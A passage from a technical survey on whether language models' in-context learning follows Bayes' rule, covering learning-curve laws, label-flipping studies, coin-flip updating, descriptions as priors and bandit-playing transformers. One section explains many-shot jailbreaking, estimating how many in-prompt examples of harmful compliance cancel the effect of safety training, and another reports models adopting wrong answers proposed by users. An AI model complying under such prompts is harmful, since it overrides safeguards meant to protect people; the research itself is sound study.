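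| Law | GINC, fit to the whole curve | GINC, rest of the curve predicted from the first 5% | Pretrained models, fit to the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic in $\log n$ | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

All four laws fit complete curves about equally well, and most of the differences for pretrained models were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law is better at predicting the rest of a GINC curve from its beginning, but this advantage depends on which parameters the tasks share. When Arora and colleagues let every pair of tasks have its own probability, the prediction error rose to 0.182, the worst of all. With a different way of sharing parameters, it was 0.060, hardly better than the power law. The advantage may therefore come more from having few free parameters,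 shared in a suitable way, than from Bayes' rule.

The fitted values make sense on GINC. The priors were roughly equal for the five sources, as in training, and $K$ was higher when the examples were longer. Arora and colleagues consider their results compatible with Bayesian learning but not proof of it, because non-Bayesian laws fit equally well.

We also can't use the law to determine how efficient a model is compared with the best possible learner. A fitted $K$ of 0.5 could mean that the examples are repetitive, or that the model uses only half the evidence in them.

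### Evidence that adds up too slowly

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) finds that evidence in language models grows more slowly than the number of examples $N$, in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$. For an exact Bayesian with independent examples, $\alpha$ would be zero. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same form to work out when a model should start to favour a hypothesis:

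$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

where $b$ is the log of the hypothesis's prior odds, which is negative for an unlikely hypothesis, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is one bit. The model then needs 100 examples to overcome prior odds of 1 to 1,024, while the exact predictor needs 10. At odds of 1 to a million, the model needs about 400 and the exact predictor about 20. The less likely the task is in advance, the further the model falls behind. One possible explanation is that repeated examples in ordinary text often overlap in what they reveal, so a prior learned from such text would correctly give the later ones less weight. If so, the prompts in these experiments are unusual, and the reduced weight is wrong for them.

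### What post-training changes

Arora and colleagues used their law to test whether further training to discourage a behaviour lowers the model's prior for that behaviour or removes its knowledge of how to do it. They fine-tuned transformers on only one of GINC's five sources. After enough fine-tuning, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to that source, and larger transformers needed more fine-tuning to reach this point. With smaller amounts of fine-tuning, the prior changed much more than the transformers' knowledge of each source. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, lowered the probabilities of correct tokens even for the preferred source, and all four laws fitted less well as this training continued.

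The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had lower fitted priors on harmful answers and on three undesirable personality traits than the version before tuning. But enough examples of the unwanted behaviour in the prompt still raised its posterior probability to near the maximum in both versions.

If training makes a behaviour a thousand times less likely before the model sees any examples, and each example adds one bit of evidence, doubling the behaviour's odds, then ten more examples cancel the effect of the training. This would account for *many-shot jailbreaking*, in which a user fills a prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. If evidence adds up more slowly, the attack needs more examples but still works eventually.

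The finding that the unwanted behaviour returns is solid, because it appears in the model's raw probabilities. The explanation in terms of priors is less certain, since a lower prior and a lower $K$ both delay the rise of the curve and can be told apart only by how steeply it rises.

The experiments in *Belief Dynamics* give some independent support for treating the prior as a separate quantity. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations, and this shifted the learning curve left or right depending on the vector's sign. When the curve shifted left, the model needed fewer examples to reach the same point.

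### Prompts with hundreds of examples

An exact Bayesian predictor's expected loss never rises when it gets another example of the task, since at worst it could ignore the example. Language models sometimes get worse with more examples. In *AdapShot* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a language-understanding test peaked at 78% with 256 examples, then gradually declined. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on science questions fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports a sharp drop beyond 900 examples, which was smaller for a model with 14 billion weights than for one with 7 billion.

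Drops of a few points in accuracy could be partly chance, and accuracy can fall even while log loss improves. A sharp drop is harder to explain in these ways. The most likely cause is that the model has had little training on prompts with hundreds of short examples, which are rare in pretraining data.

Extra training on prompts with many examples helps. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) continued a language model's pretraining on prediction tasks with many examples, then tested it on data in tables. Its accuracy rose steadily from 8 examples to 1,024, even though the longest test prompts had four times as many tokens as those in the extra training. Between 8 and 512 examples it gained over 15%, compared with about 1.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 4.7% for its GPT-5-mini, both from 2025. This counts against the idea that in-context learning must stall on long prompts, but it doesn't show that the model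 learns at close to the optimal rate, because nobody knows that rate for these tables.

### The same examples used for fine-tuning

Another way to detect unused information is to give the same examples to a different learning method. If fine-tuning on the examples produces better answers than putting them in the prompt, they must have contained information that the prompted model didn't use.

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with Google's Gemma 2 models on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. It also tests a combination of the two methods, which fine-tunes the model on prompts that each contain several examples and includes examples in the prompt again when the model answers new questions.

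They chose settings such as the learning rate without holding data back. They tested the model on each example before training on it, and kept the settings with the best cumulative score. When the score is log loss, this cumulative score is also what a Bayesian would use to compare models.

The table shows average accuracy on 100 test questions per task. The larger dataset had 150 examples for most tasks.

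| Method | 2B model, 30 examples | 2B model, about 150 | 27B model, 30 examples | 27B model, about 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.2% | 37.6% | 64.6% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 27.3% | 50.7% | 62.6% | 72.6% |
| Both | 55.3% | 67.5% | 72.3% | 81.8% |

With 30 examples, prompting was better than fine-tuning. Having about 150 examples available did not improve the prompted models, even though Bornschein and colleagues tried prompts with up to 100 examples and reported the best result. Fine-tuning the 27B model on the same data raised its accuracy by ten points. The combined method did better with 30 examples than prompting did with any number they tried, so on these tasks prompting needs at least three times as many examples to match it, and possibly no number would be enough.

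The prompts usually contained no instructions, so some of that difference may come from fine-tuning teaching the models what kind of answer to give rather than how to do the tasks. The plateau also depends on the model and the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model, improved from 72.8% to 76.6% through prompting alone. On 11 easier language tasks, the 27B model scored 82.5% with prompting, 82.6% with fine-tuning, and 86.4% with both.

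A Bayesian learner stops improving if its prior excludes the right task, so a plateau doesn't by itself show that a model violates Bayes' rule. Such a prior would also explain why prompting stalls on the hard reasoning problems and does better on familiar language tasks. Fine-tuning can get past the plateau because it changes the model's weights, and therefore its prior.

Examples in the prompt still help after fine-tuning. When fine-tuned on about 150 examples, the 27B model scored nine points higher if its prompt also contained examples. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) also combines prompting with training, but leaves the model's weights unchanged. It takes the model's internal representation of the examples in its prompt and adjusts it by gradient descent on the same examples. This worked much better than adjusting a prompt that did not start from the examples, and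 about as well as updating the model's weights for each task.

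## How language models weigh instructions and prior knowledge against examples

A Bayesian learner whose prior strongly favours one task needs little evidence to settle on it and a lot to abandon it. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) tested something close to this by giving the examples in classification prompts random labels, so a negative film review might be labelled "positive". Accuracy on new questions barely fell. The paper concluded that examples mostly show a model the format, the possible labels and the kind of input, and that the model already knows the task.

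In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues flipped the labels in the prompt's examples, marking every positive review as negative and every negative one as positive. They reported that small models kept giving the ordinary labels, while the largest models of the time switched to the flipped ones. This suggested that large models can learn a mapping from a prompt even when it contradicts their training.

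### Why random and flipped labels test different things

A single Bayesian learner could produce both results. Suppose it starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of the ordinary labelling rule over the flipped one, and assumes that 5% of labels are mistakes under either rule. Each label that fits the ordinary rule multiplies those odds by 19, and each label that contradicts it divides them by 19. With random labels, these factors roughly cancel, so the learner keeps giving ordinary answers. With flipped labels, three examples are enough to make the flipped rule more likely, since $19^3 = 6{,}859$ is greater than 999.

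The learner should also consider that the labels might be random. If 8 of 16 labels fit the ordinary rule, the sequence is about 590,000 times as probable under random labelling as under the ordinary rule with 5% mistakes. The learner should then give each label a probability near one half, unless its prior probability for random labelling was extremely small. Its top answer is still the ordinary label, because the ordinary rule remains 999 times as likely as the flipped one. Accuracy depends only on the top answer, so it can stay the same even when the labels greatly change the learner's probabilities. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth reported in 2024 that models' predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt, but that models have difficulty overriding the preferences they acquired in pretraining.

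More recent results for small models are mixed. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), models that saw flipped examples gave the flipped label for 51.6% of IMDB film reviews and 52.6% of sentences in SST-2, another test of sentiment, which is about what guessing between two labels would produce. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but any model would score zero because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

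*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models with as few as 1.2 billion weights could learn flipped labels on tasks that test understanding of a text, such as detecting hate speech. These included Mamba models, which do not use attention, though models with attention gained the most from extra examples. Part of the gain may come from a low starting point, because a model that gives ordinary answers scores poorly on flipped labels before it sees any examples. Even so, small size alone doesn't seem to prevent a model from learning flipped labels.

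### A stated bias and observed flips

Coin flips allow a more exact test than film reviews, which have no known prior. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open models 50 versions of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and found that every model assigned a higher probability to heads than to tails.

They then stated in the prompt how often the coin landed heads. Models without instruction tuning mostly gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80% regardless of this figure. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated figure was close to 0% or 100%. In the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion weights, larger models did no better than smaller ones.

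Actual flips had much more influence. Three were enough to improve the forecasts considerably, although even a hundred did not bring them all the way to the true bias. To study the updating itself, Gupta and colleagues gave models 100 flips in which the coin's bias changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. They compared the forecasts with a Bayesian update that gradually forgets old flips:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + [\text{heads}], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + [\text{tails}], \qquad \text{forecast} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

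The bracket is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. With $\gamma=1$, this is the ordinary update of a beta prior. The best-fitting values of $\gamma$ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the total of the pseudo-counts levels off at $1/(1-\gamma)$, however long the prompt is. Llama-3.1-8B, with $\gamma=0.88$, therefore forecasts from the equivalent of about eight flips, and OLMoE, with $\gamma=0.33$, from about one and a half. Once the total has levelled off, the rule is the same as exponential smoothing, so the order of the flips affects the forecast.

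Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of their errors come from poor priors. Their fitted values don't support the second conclusion very well. A Bayesian who expected the coin to change would also give old flips less weight, but one change in a hundred flips doesn't justify relying almost entirely on the last one or two.

The stated bias may have had so little effect because of how the forecast was measured. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured a model's forecast in two ways, by the probability it gives heads as the next outcome and by its answer when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred flips. A slope of 1 means that the forecast moves one for one with the information in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the next-outcome probability followed a list of 64 flips with a slope of 0.74, but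 a stated rate with a slope of only 0.01. The model's answer about the next hundred flips instead followed the stated rate and barely changed with the list, with a slope of 0.02.

So Gupta and colleagues measured the forecast that a statement affects least. This explains their result but counts against the Bayesian account, because a Bayesian would answer both questions from the same posterior and give the same number. The two measures agree more closely in larger models. In Qwen3.8-27B, the explicit estimate followed the list with a slope of 0.97.

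### What a description is worth

If an instruction correctly states a coin's bias, example flips add no information about that bias. But most instructions leave part of the task open, and some are wrong or out of date. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong) treats a description as a prior that has a *specificity* and a *reliability*. Specificity is how little uncertainty the description leaves when it describes the right task, and reliability is the probability that it does.

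They work this out for linear regression, where the task is a hidden list $w$ of $d$ numbers and the noise has variance 1. Without a description, each entry of $w$ has mean 0 and variance $\tau_0^2$. A description supplies a guess $m$ that, if relevant, is within about $\tau$ of $w$ in each entry. The learner's prior is then

$$P(w\mid m) = p\,\mathcal N(m,\,\tau^2 I) + (1-p)\,\mathcal N(0,\,\tau_0^2 I)$$

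where $\mathcal N$ is a Gaussian with the given mean and variance, $p$ is the reliability, and the specificity is the precision $c=1/\tau^2$.

They measure a description's value by its *effective sample size*, the number of extra examples that would reduce the prediction error as much as the description does. If $R$ is the expected squared error and $n$ the number of examples already in the prompt, we look for the number $n^*$ that satisfies

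$$R_{\text{without description}}(n^*) = R_{\text{with description}}(n)$$

The effective sample size is $n^*-n$.

Take a description that is certainly relevant, with no examples. Each entry of $w$ is uncertain by $\tau^2 = 1/c$, so the total error is $d/c$. A learner with $t$ examples, no description and very little prior knowledge has an average error of $d/(t-d-1)$. The errors are equal when

$$\frac{d}{c} = \frac{d}{t-d-1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = c+d+1$$

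For five unknown numbers ($d = 5$) and $\tau = 0.1$, the precision $c$ is 100 and the description is worth about 106 examples. If the examples were equally informative about every direction of $w$, the error without a description would be $d/t$ and the description would be worth exactly $c$ examples. Random inputs cover some directions poorly, so matching the description takes another $d+1$ examples.

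The description's value declines towards about $c$ as examples fill in the poorly covered directions. With 100 examples already in the prompt, this description is worth another 103 examples. A partial description can instead become more valuable as examples are added. If it specifies only three of the five numbers, it is worth 3.2 examples at first, because the other two numbers cause nearly all the error. Once 100 examples have provided good estimates of those two, it is worth 44.

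### Descriptions that may be wrong

Even a small chance that the description is irrelevant greatly lowers its initial value. With no examples to check it against, the best estimate of $w$ is $pm$, the guess scaled down by its reliability. A relevant guess accounts for $\tau_0^2-\tau^2$ of the variance in each entry, and an irrelevant one is unrelated to $w$, so the expected error per entry is

$$\mathbb E\,(w_i - p\,m_i)^2 = \tau_0^2 - p^2(\tau_0^2-\tau^2)$$

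Making the description more specific reduces $\tau$, but the error can't fall below $(1-p^2)\tau_0^2$. At a reliability of $p = 0.9$, at least 19% of the original error remains.

To convert this into examples, suppose again that the learner knows very little without the description, so $\tau_0$ is large. Each of the first few examples then settles one direction of $w$ and leaves the others as uncertain as before, so the error after $t$ examples is about $(d-t)\tau_0^2$. This equals the minimum error with a description, $d(1-p^2)\tau_0^2$, when $t = p^2d$, so a description with a reliability of 0.9 is worth at most about four examples when $d$ is 5. For the prior variance of 10 that Nguyen and colleagues use, the limit is 4.7. Raising the precision from 1 to 100 increases the value of this description only from 4.1 to 4.7 examples, compared with an increase from 5.9 to 106 for a fully reliable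 one.

The limit contains $p^2$ rather than $p$ because the learner can't observe whether the description is relevant. If it could, it would use the full guess when the description was relevant and ignore the guess otherwise, which would raise the limit to $pd$, or 4.5 examples. Because it can't, it has to give the guess only partial weight, which makes its estimate worse even when the description is right.

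Examples raise the limit by showing whether the description fits. With a precision of 100 and a reliability of 0.9, the description is worth 4.6 examples when the prompt contains three, 18.5 when it contains eight and 83.5 when it contains a hundred. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend adding examples to any instruction that might be wrong. The exact values depend on their Gaussian model, but they show that some minimum error exists for any pair of priors with finite variance. Their model treats a description as either entirely relevant or entirely irrelevant, while real instructions are often right about some parts of a task and wrong about others.

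Small transformers trained on this regression problem came fairly close to the exact predictor. With a precision of 10 and full reliability, a description was worth 14.3 examples to the networks and 16.1 to the exact predictor. The networks had learned the reliability from their training data. When all the test descriptions were relevant, networks trained with 10% irrelevant descriptions still discounted each one by about that much, as a Bayesian with the training distribution as its prior would, and got only 60% of the available value.

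### Six language models

For pretrained models, Nguyen and colleagues stated both properties in the prompt and used a simpler problem. Each prompt listed numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60 and asked for the next number. The description added a sentence saying where the mean of those numbers came from, for example a bell curve centred on 510 with a standard deviation of 30. The Bayesian answer is a weighted average,

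$$\frac{c\,m + n\,\bar y}{c+n}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of the $n$ numbers listed and $c$ is the description's precision measured in examples. For a stated standard deviation of 10, $c = 60^2/10^2 = 36$. If the stated mean is 510 and four listed numbers average 550, the answer should be 514. With a stated standard deviation of 30, $c$ is only 4 and the answer should be 530.

Five models ran both with and without reasoning (writing out their working before answering). A sixth, Claude Haiku 5.5, ran only with reasoning. The most specific descriptions were worth 34.6 examples to the Bayesian reference. Without reasoning, none of the five models reached a third of that value. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B had typical errors within 0.3 of the reference's, which was about 9.4. Haiku 5.5 did noticeably worse than the reference when the prompt had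 only one example, and gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic mistakes.

A specific description also contains a more accurate guess, so a model could do well just by staying close to the stated mean. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues kept the accurate guesses but gave their standard deviation as 30 instead of 10. The description's value fell to 13.7 examples for the reference and to between 11 and 14 for GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B. These models were therefore using the stated standard deviation.

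In the last test, the prompt said that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, and it was wrong that often. This reduced the description's value to the reference from 34.6 examples to 5.0. A predictor that kept assuming 90% reliability whatever the examples showed would get a value of only 0.3 examples. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched the reference, and Haiku 5.5 got about two thirds of the reference's value. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 got a value of about 1 example, so they made little use of the evidence that a description was wrong.

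For the three open-weight models, the runs with and without reasoning also differed in other ways, such as the software that ran them. Opus 4.6's runs differed only in the reasoning setting and showed the same large gap. These results are good evidence that reasoning causes the gap, though only for prompts that state every quantity the formula needs, including a standard deviation, which real instructions rarely give.

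### The same evidence in different forms

Even without a description, a model has to judge how much its existing evidence is worth. Sixty-four flips and a sentence giving the number of heads and tails among them contain the same information about a coin, so a Bayesian should respond to new flips in the same way after either. Li and colleagues tested this by adding 16 new flips to each kind of prompt. They fitted the new forecast as

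$$\text{forecast} = \text{constant} + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa$$

where $\pi$ is the proportion of heads in the old evidence and $\kappa$ the proportion in the new flips. The *weight* of the old evidence is $16\,a/S$. For a Bayesian with a uniform prior, $a = 64/82$ and $S = 16/82$, which gives a weight of exactly 64.

Across nine open models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, the old evidence had a weight of 20 to 53 when presented as a list and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The table shows four of the larger models, which answered without reasoning. They were asked for either the number of heads in the next hundred flips or the probability of heads on the next flip.

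| Model | List, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | List, next flip | Summary, next flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

No single prior could explain a row of this table, because the evidence is the same in every column. The errors also go in both directions, so no simple correction would fix them. This matters for AI agents that replace long records with summaries to save space, because an agent might make the same forecast from the summary as from the record, then revise that forecast far too easily or hardly at all.

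How a model treats an instruction also depends on the question. Li and colleagues found that four models revised a probability they had been instructed to assume when asked about the next flip, but no model did when asked about the next hundred flips. A Bayesian firmly instructed to treat a probability as exact has no reason to update it, so revising it isn't a better use of evidence, and revising it for only one of the two questions is inconsistent.

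### Knowledge from training

It is harder to test how models weigh what they learned in training, because it isn't in the prompt. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured it by recording the probabilities a model gave to possible answers before they showed it a proposed answer from a tool or a user. If $v$ is the proposed answer and $y$ an alternative, their model of the result is

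$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = k\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \text{evidence}$$

where $q$ is the model's distribution before the proposal and $p$ its distribution afterwards. Bayes' rule requires $k=1$. On arithmetic questions, all nine models they measured had a $k$ between 0.20 and 0.65.

For example, $4\times28+15$ is 127, but suppose a calculator reports 137. If a model initially gave odds of 100 to 1 for 127 over 137, and took the report to favour 137 by a factor of 20, it should still prefer 127 by 5 to 1. With $k=0.4$, its original odds shrink to $100^{0.4}$, or about 6.3 to 1, so it prefers 137 by about 3 to 1.

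A low $k$ could be rational if the model expected the source to make the same mistakes it does. A plausible wrong answer from such a source would be weaker evidence than an implausible one, which would partly cancel the prior. But $k$ should then be lower for users' statements than for tool results, since users seem more likely than calculators to share a language model's mistakes, and it was higher. It is also hard to defend that, in some logic problems, models adopted a proposed answer 93 to 100% of the time even though they correctly judged it invalid when asked about it separately.

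Scientific evidence also moves some models more than others. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), 16 pieces of evidence raised the odds that models gave the true outcome by a factor of about 2.7 for Qwen3 without reasoning and 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. These factors exclude each model's initial belief, but they don't show which model updated better, because a model that already knows most of what the evidence implies has less to learn from it.

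One practical approach is to have the language model supply the prior and let ordinary software do the updating. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) asked language models for a best guess and a standard deviation for each coefficient of a linear model, worded the task 100 ways, and combined the replies into a prior. When predicting urinary tract infections in people with dementia, the linear model with this prior was as accurate after about 15 labelled cases as it was with an uninformative prior more than six months later in the study.

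They also asked the language models to predict directly from examples, and worked out the prior those predictions implied. This implied prior was less informative than the one the same models gave when asked for it, and on real data their updating matched Bayes' rule only some of the time. The tests used older models such as GPT-4-turbo. Still, the result fits Li and colleagues' finding that a model can hold information in a form that only some questions bring out.

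### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Another approach is to train the model to update its beliefs better. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then sees which one the user prefers. Each of 624 possible users has a different set of preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. An exact Bayesian assistant starts by treating all 624 as equally likely and rules out those that don't fit the user's choices.

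After five rounds, the Bayesian assistant was right 81% of the time, up from 58% after one round. The best of eight language models reached 58%, and most hardly improved after the first round. Giving the models 30 rounds or prompting them to reason step by step didn't help much, though none of them was trained the way today's reasoning models are.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models. In *oracle teaching*, the models learned from conversations in which the assistant always picked the user's preferred flight. In *Bayesian teaching*, they learned from the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds. These are the final accuracies for Gemma 2 9B, which trained only on flights:

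| Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Oracle teaching | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Bayesian teaching | 76% | 66% | 73% |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same order on all three tasks, although for Qwen the two kinds of teaching were only three points apart on web shopping. Web shopping is a better test of transfer than the hotel task because it uses descriptions of real products, while the hotel task has the same structure as the flight task. Training directly on shopping data worked better than either kind of teaching.

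Training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses, which are sometimes wrong, works better than training on the right answers. By the argument about log loss, both kinds of training should eventually lead to the same top recommendation, because the Bayesian assistant predicts the user's choice from limited evidence. But its guesses depend only on what the conversation has revealed, so they are a less noisy training signal than the right answers, which in early rounds also depend on preferences that nobody could yet know. The advantage therefore probably comes from learning the same rule from less data.

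The researchers also tested the models on choices made by 500 people. The original models did well after one round, probably because most people prefer cheap flights, but they did not improve with more rounds. The models with Bayesian teaching did improve, and they beat the Bayesian assistant that had taught them. That assistant's calculations wrongly assumed that people always choose according to their stated preferences. A model with prior knowledge of how people behave can do better than an assistant that updates exactly on a wrong assumption, even if the model's own updating is only approximate.

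### What reasoning shows about the forward pass

Filbry and colleagues separated updating from background knowledge more completely. In their ProteinWorld test, a model must identify which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to. The prompt gives the prior probabilities and the properties of every class, and explains how each experiment works. After each experiment, the model states its posterior.

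Without reasoning, all five models were far from the correct posterior within a few experiments, even when there was a simple formula for it. By the end, they gave the right class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian that chose its own experiments did. Newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the Bayesian at finding the right class. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

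In a harder version, the posterior has no simple formula and has to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation but, limited to text output, invented the results. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and its error fell almost to zero.

These successes don't show that the forward pass, the single computation that produces each token, is Bayesian. A person can apply Bayes' rule from a textbook without having Bayesian intuitions. Similarly, a reasoning model writes down the formula and works through the arithmetic, and each forward pass only has to produce the next step. Li and colleagues found direct signs of this. When models reasoned, they wrote out the counts of heads and tails, and if a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total. With reasoning, 64 old flips had a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Reasoning may not help at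 all when there is no formula to follow. He and colleagues used their Martingale Score to show that models' confidence drifted in a predictable direction as they reasoned about open-ended questions.

The failures without reasoning are also inconclusive, because the argument from training loss is about a model's probabilities for the next piece of text, while Filbry and colleagues tested stated posteriors and Nguyen and colleagues tested numerical answers. A network might predict coin flips well but be poor at stating probabilities. Evidence about next-token probabilities is more relevant, but it is mixed. Models' forecasts move towards the observed frequency of heads, but a list of 64 flips had a weight of only 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, and lists of any length had a weight of 3 to 7 in Qwen3-8B.

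Li and colleagues suggest that a model re-reads the prompt every time it answers, rather than storing a tally of its evidence. When they blocked later tokens in Llama-3.1-8B from attending to the first 48 of 64 flips, the list kept only 0.29 of its weight. Copying the activations at the end of a long list into a short one did not give the short list the long one's weight. Re-reading is compatible with Bayesian inference, and Feder and Urbanke proposed that small transformers gather their counts in much the same way. But those transformers recovered both the right amount of evidence and the right proportion of heads, which the forward passes of these language models mostly did not.

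## Whether transformers trained to choose actions sample from a posterior

The argument from log loss applies to anything a network learns to predict from its prompt. If a network is trained to predict the best arm of a bandit, its ideal output is the posterior probability that each arm is best. Posterior sampling pulls each arm with exactly that probability, so the network could learn to explore like a posterior sampler, by sampling actions from its predictions, without being trained to explore.

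Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, built the *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* (DPT) on this idea. For each training example, they draw a bandit from a known distribution, generate a record of pulls and rewards, and look up the arm with the highest expected reward. The transformer learns to predict that arm from the record. On a new bandit, the trained network starts with an empty record. It samples an arm from its predicted probabilities, pulls it, adds the result to the record and repeats. Its weights stay fixed throughout.

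### From naming the best arm to posterior sampling

Let $\theta$ stand for the arms' payout probabilities, $a^*(\theta)$ for the best arm and $D$ for the record. The forecast with the lowest expected log loss is

$$P(a^* = a \mid D) = \sum_{\theta:\,a^*(\theta)=a} P(\theta\mid D)$$

The gambler chooses between arm K, which pays with probability 0.6, and the unknown arm U. With an empty record, an ideal DPT pulls U with probability 0.4, the probability that U is better. After one pull of U, this probability rises to 0.64 if U paid and falls to 0.16 if it did not.

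The network explores only because it draws the arm at random. If it always pulled the arm with the highest probability, it would start with K, learn nothing about U, and so keep pulling K.

The derivation also depends on who produced the training records. The probability of a record under $\theta$ contains a factor for each choice of arm and a factor for each reward:

$$P(D\mid\theta) = \prod_i \pi(a_i\mid D_{i-1})\,P(r_i\mid\theta,a_i)$$

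Here $\pi$ is the rule that chose the arms. If the rule depends only on the record so far, its factors are the same for every $\theta$ and cancel out of the posterior. The ideal network is then the same whether the records come from random pulls or from a good bandit algorithm, provided both can produce the same records. But if someone who knew $\theta$ chose the arms, the choices are evidence about $\theta$, and the network learns to use them. When Lee and colleagues added pulls of the best arm to the training records, the network became more likely to choose arms that appeared often in a record. This is correct for such records but would be a mistake in a record of the network's own pulls.

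The main bandit test had five arms with average rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Over 500 pulls, DPT had about the same regret as Thompson sampling and the *upper confidence bound* method (UCB), which pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate of its average reward.

DPT can also do better than the algorithm that produced its records. In *linear* bandits, each arm has a list of features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them, so pulling one arm provides information about others. Lee and colleagues generated records with a Thompson sampler that ignored the features, yet the trained network came close to a UCB method that had the features in advance. The derivation predicts this, because the posterior depends on the distribution of bandits and not on how well the algorithm that produced the records chose its arms.

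With a change to the network, the argument extends to tasks with several steps, such as finding a hidden goal in a room. A posterior sampler draws one possible task and follows the best plan for it through a whole episode. A network that draws afresh at every step might head for one corner and then turn back towards another. Lee and colleagues' proof therefore covers a modified network, which also sees the actions it has already taken in the episode and treats them as choices by an expert who knows the task. Their experiments used the unmodified network, which still worked well. Given records of random movement with an average total reward of 1.1, it earned 61.5 on goals absent from training.

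### The regret guarantee and what it assumes

An ideal DPT is a posterior sampler, so the regret bounds for posterior sampling apply to it. For linear bandits with $d$ features, the expected regret over $T$ pulls is at most of order $d\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms, so the average regret per pull shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. The corresponding bound for a Thompson sampler that ignores the features is of order $\sqrt{AT}$ for $A$ arms. With 400 arms and five features, the first bound is a quarter of the second.

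Lee and colleagues assume that the network gives exactly the right probabilities for every record, which no trained network does. Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, replace this with a bound for networks trained on $n$ records. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the network's expected total reward differs from that of Thompson sampling by at most

$$c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal R}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N\,T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)$$

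$\mathcal N$ measures how many different behaviours the network can represent, $\varepsilon$ measures how badly its best possible weights approximate Thompson sampling, and $c$ is a constant. A large enough transformer can provably make $\varepsilon$ small for linear bandits. The factor $T^2$ appears because a mistake on any of $T$ pulls can lead to an unfamiliar record and worsen all later pulls.

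The *distribution ratio* $\mathcal R$ measures how much the training records differ from those that Thompson sampling would produce. If Thompson sampling has settled on one of five arms and the training records come from random pulls, each pull matches its choice with probability 1/5, so over 200 pulls the ratio is $5^{200}$, or about $10^{140}$. If half of the training records come from Thompson sampling itself, the ratio is at most 2. The amount of data the guarantee requires therefore depends heavily on the source of the records, even though the ideal network is the same.

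Even with a small ratio, the bound is too loose to explain the experiments. Lin and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 records of 200 pulls, half of them from Thompson sampling. With $\delta=0.05$ and every other unknown set as favourably as possible, the bound on the difference in reward is about $364c$. Total reward in this test cannot exceed 200, so the bound is uninformative unless $c$ is well below one. The network nevertheless tracked Thompson sampling closely, and both did worse than UCB.

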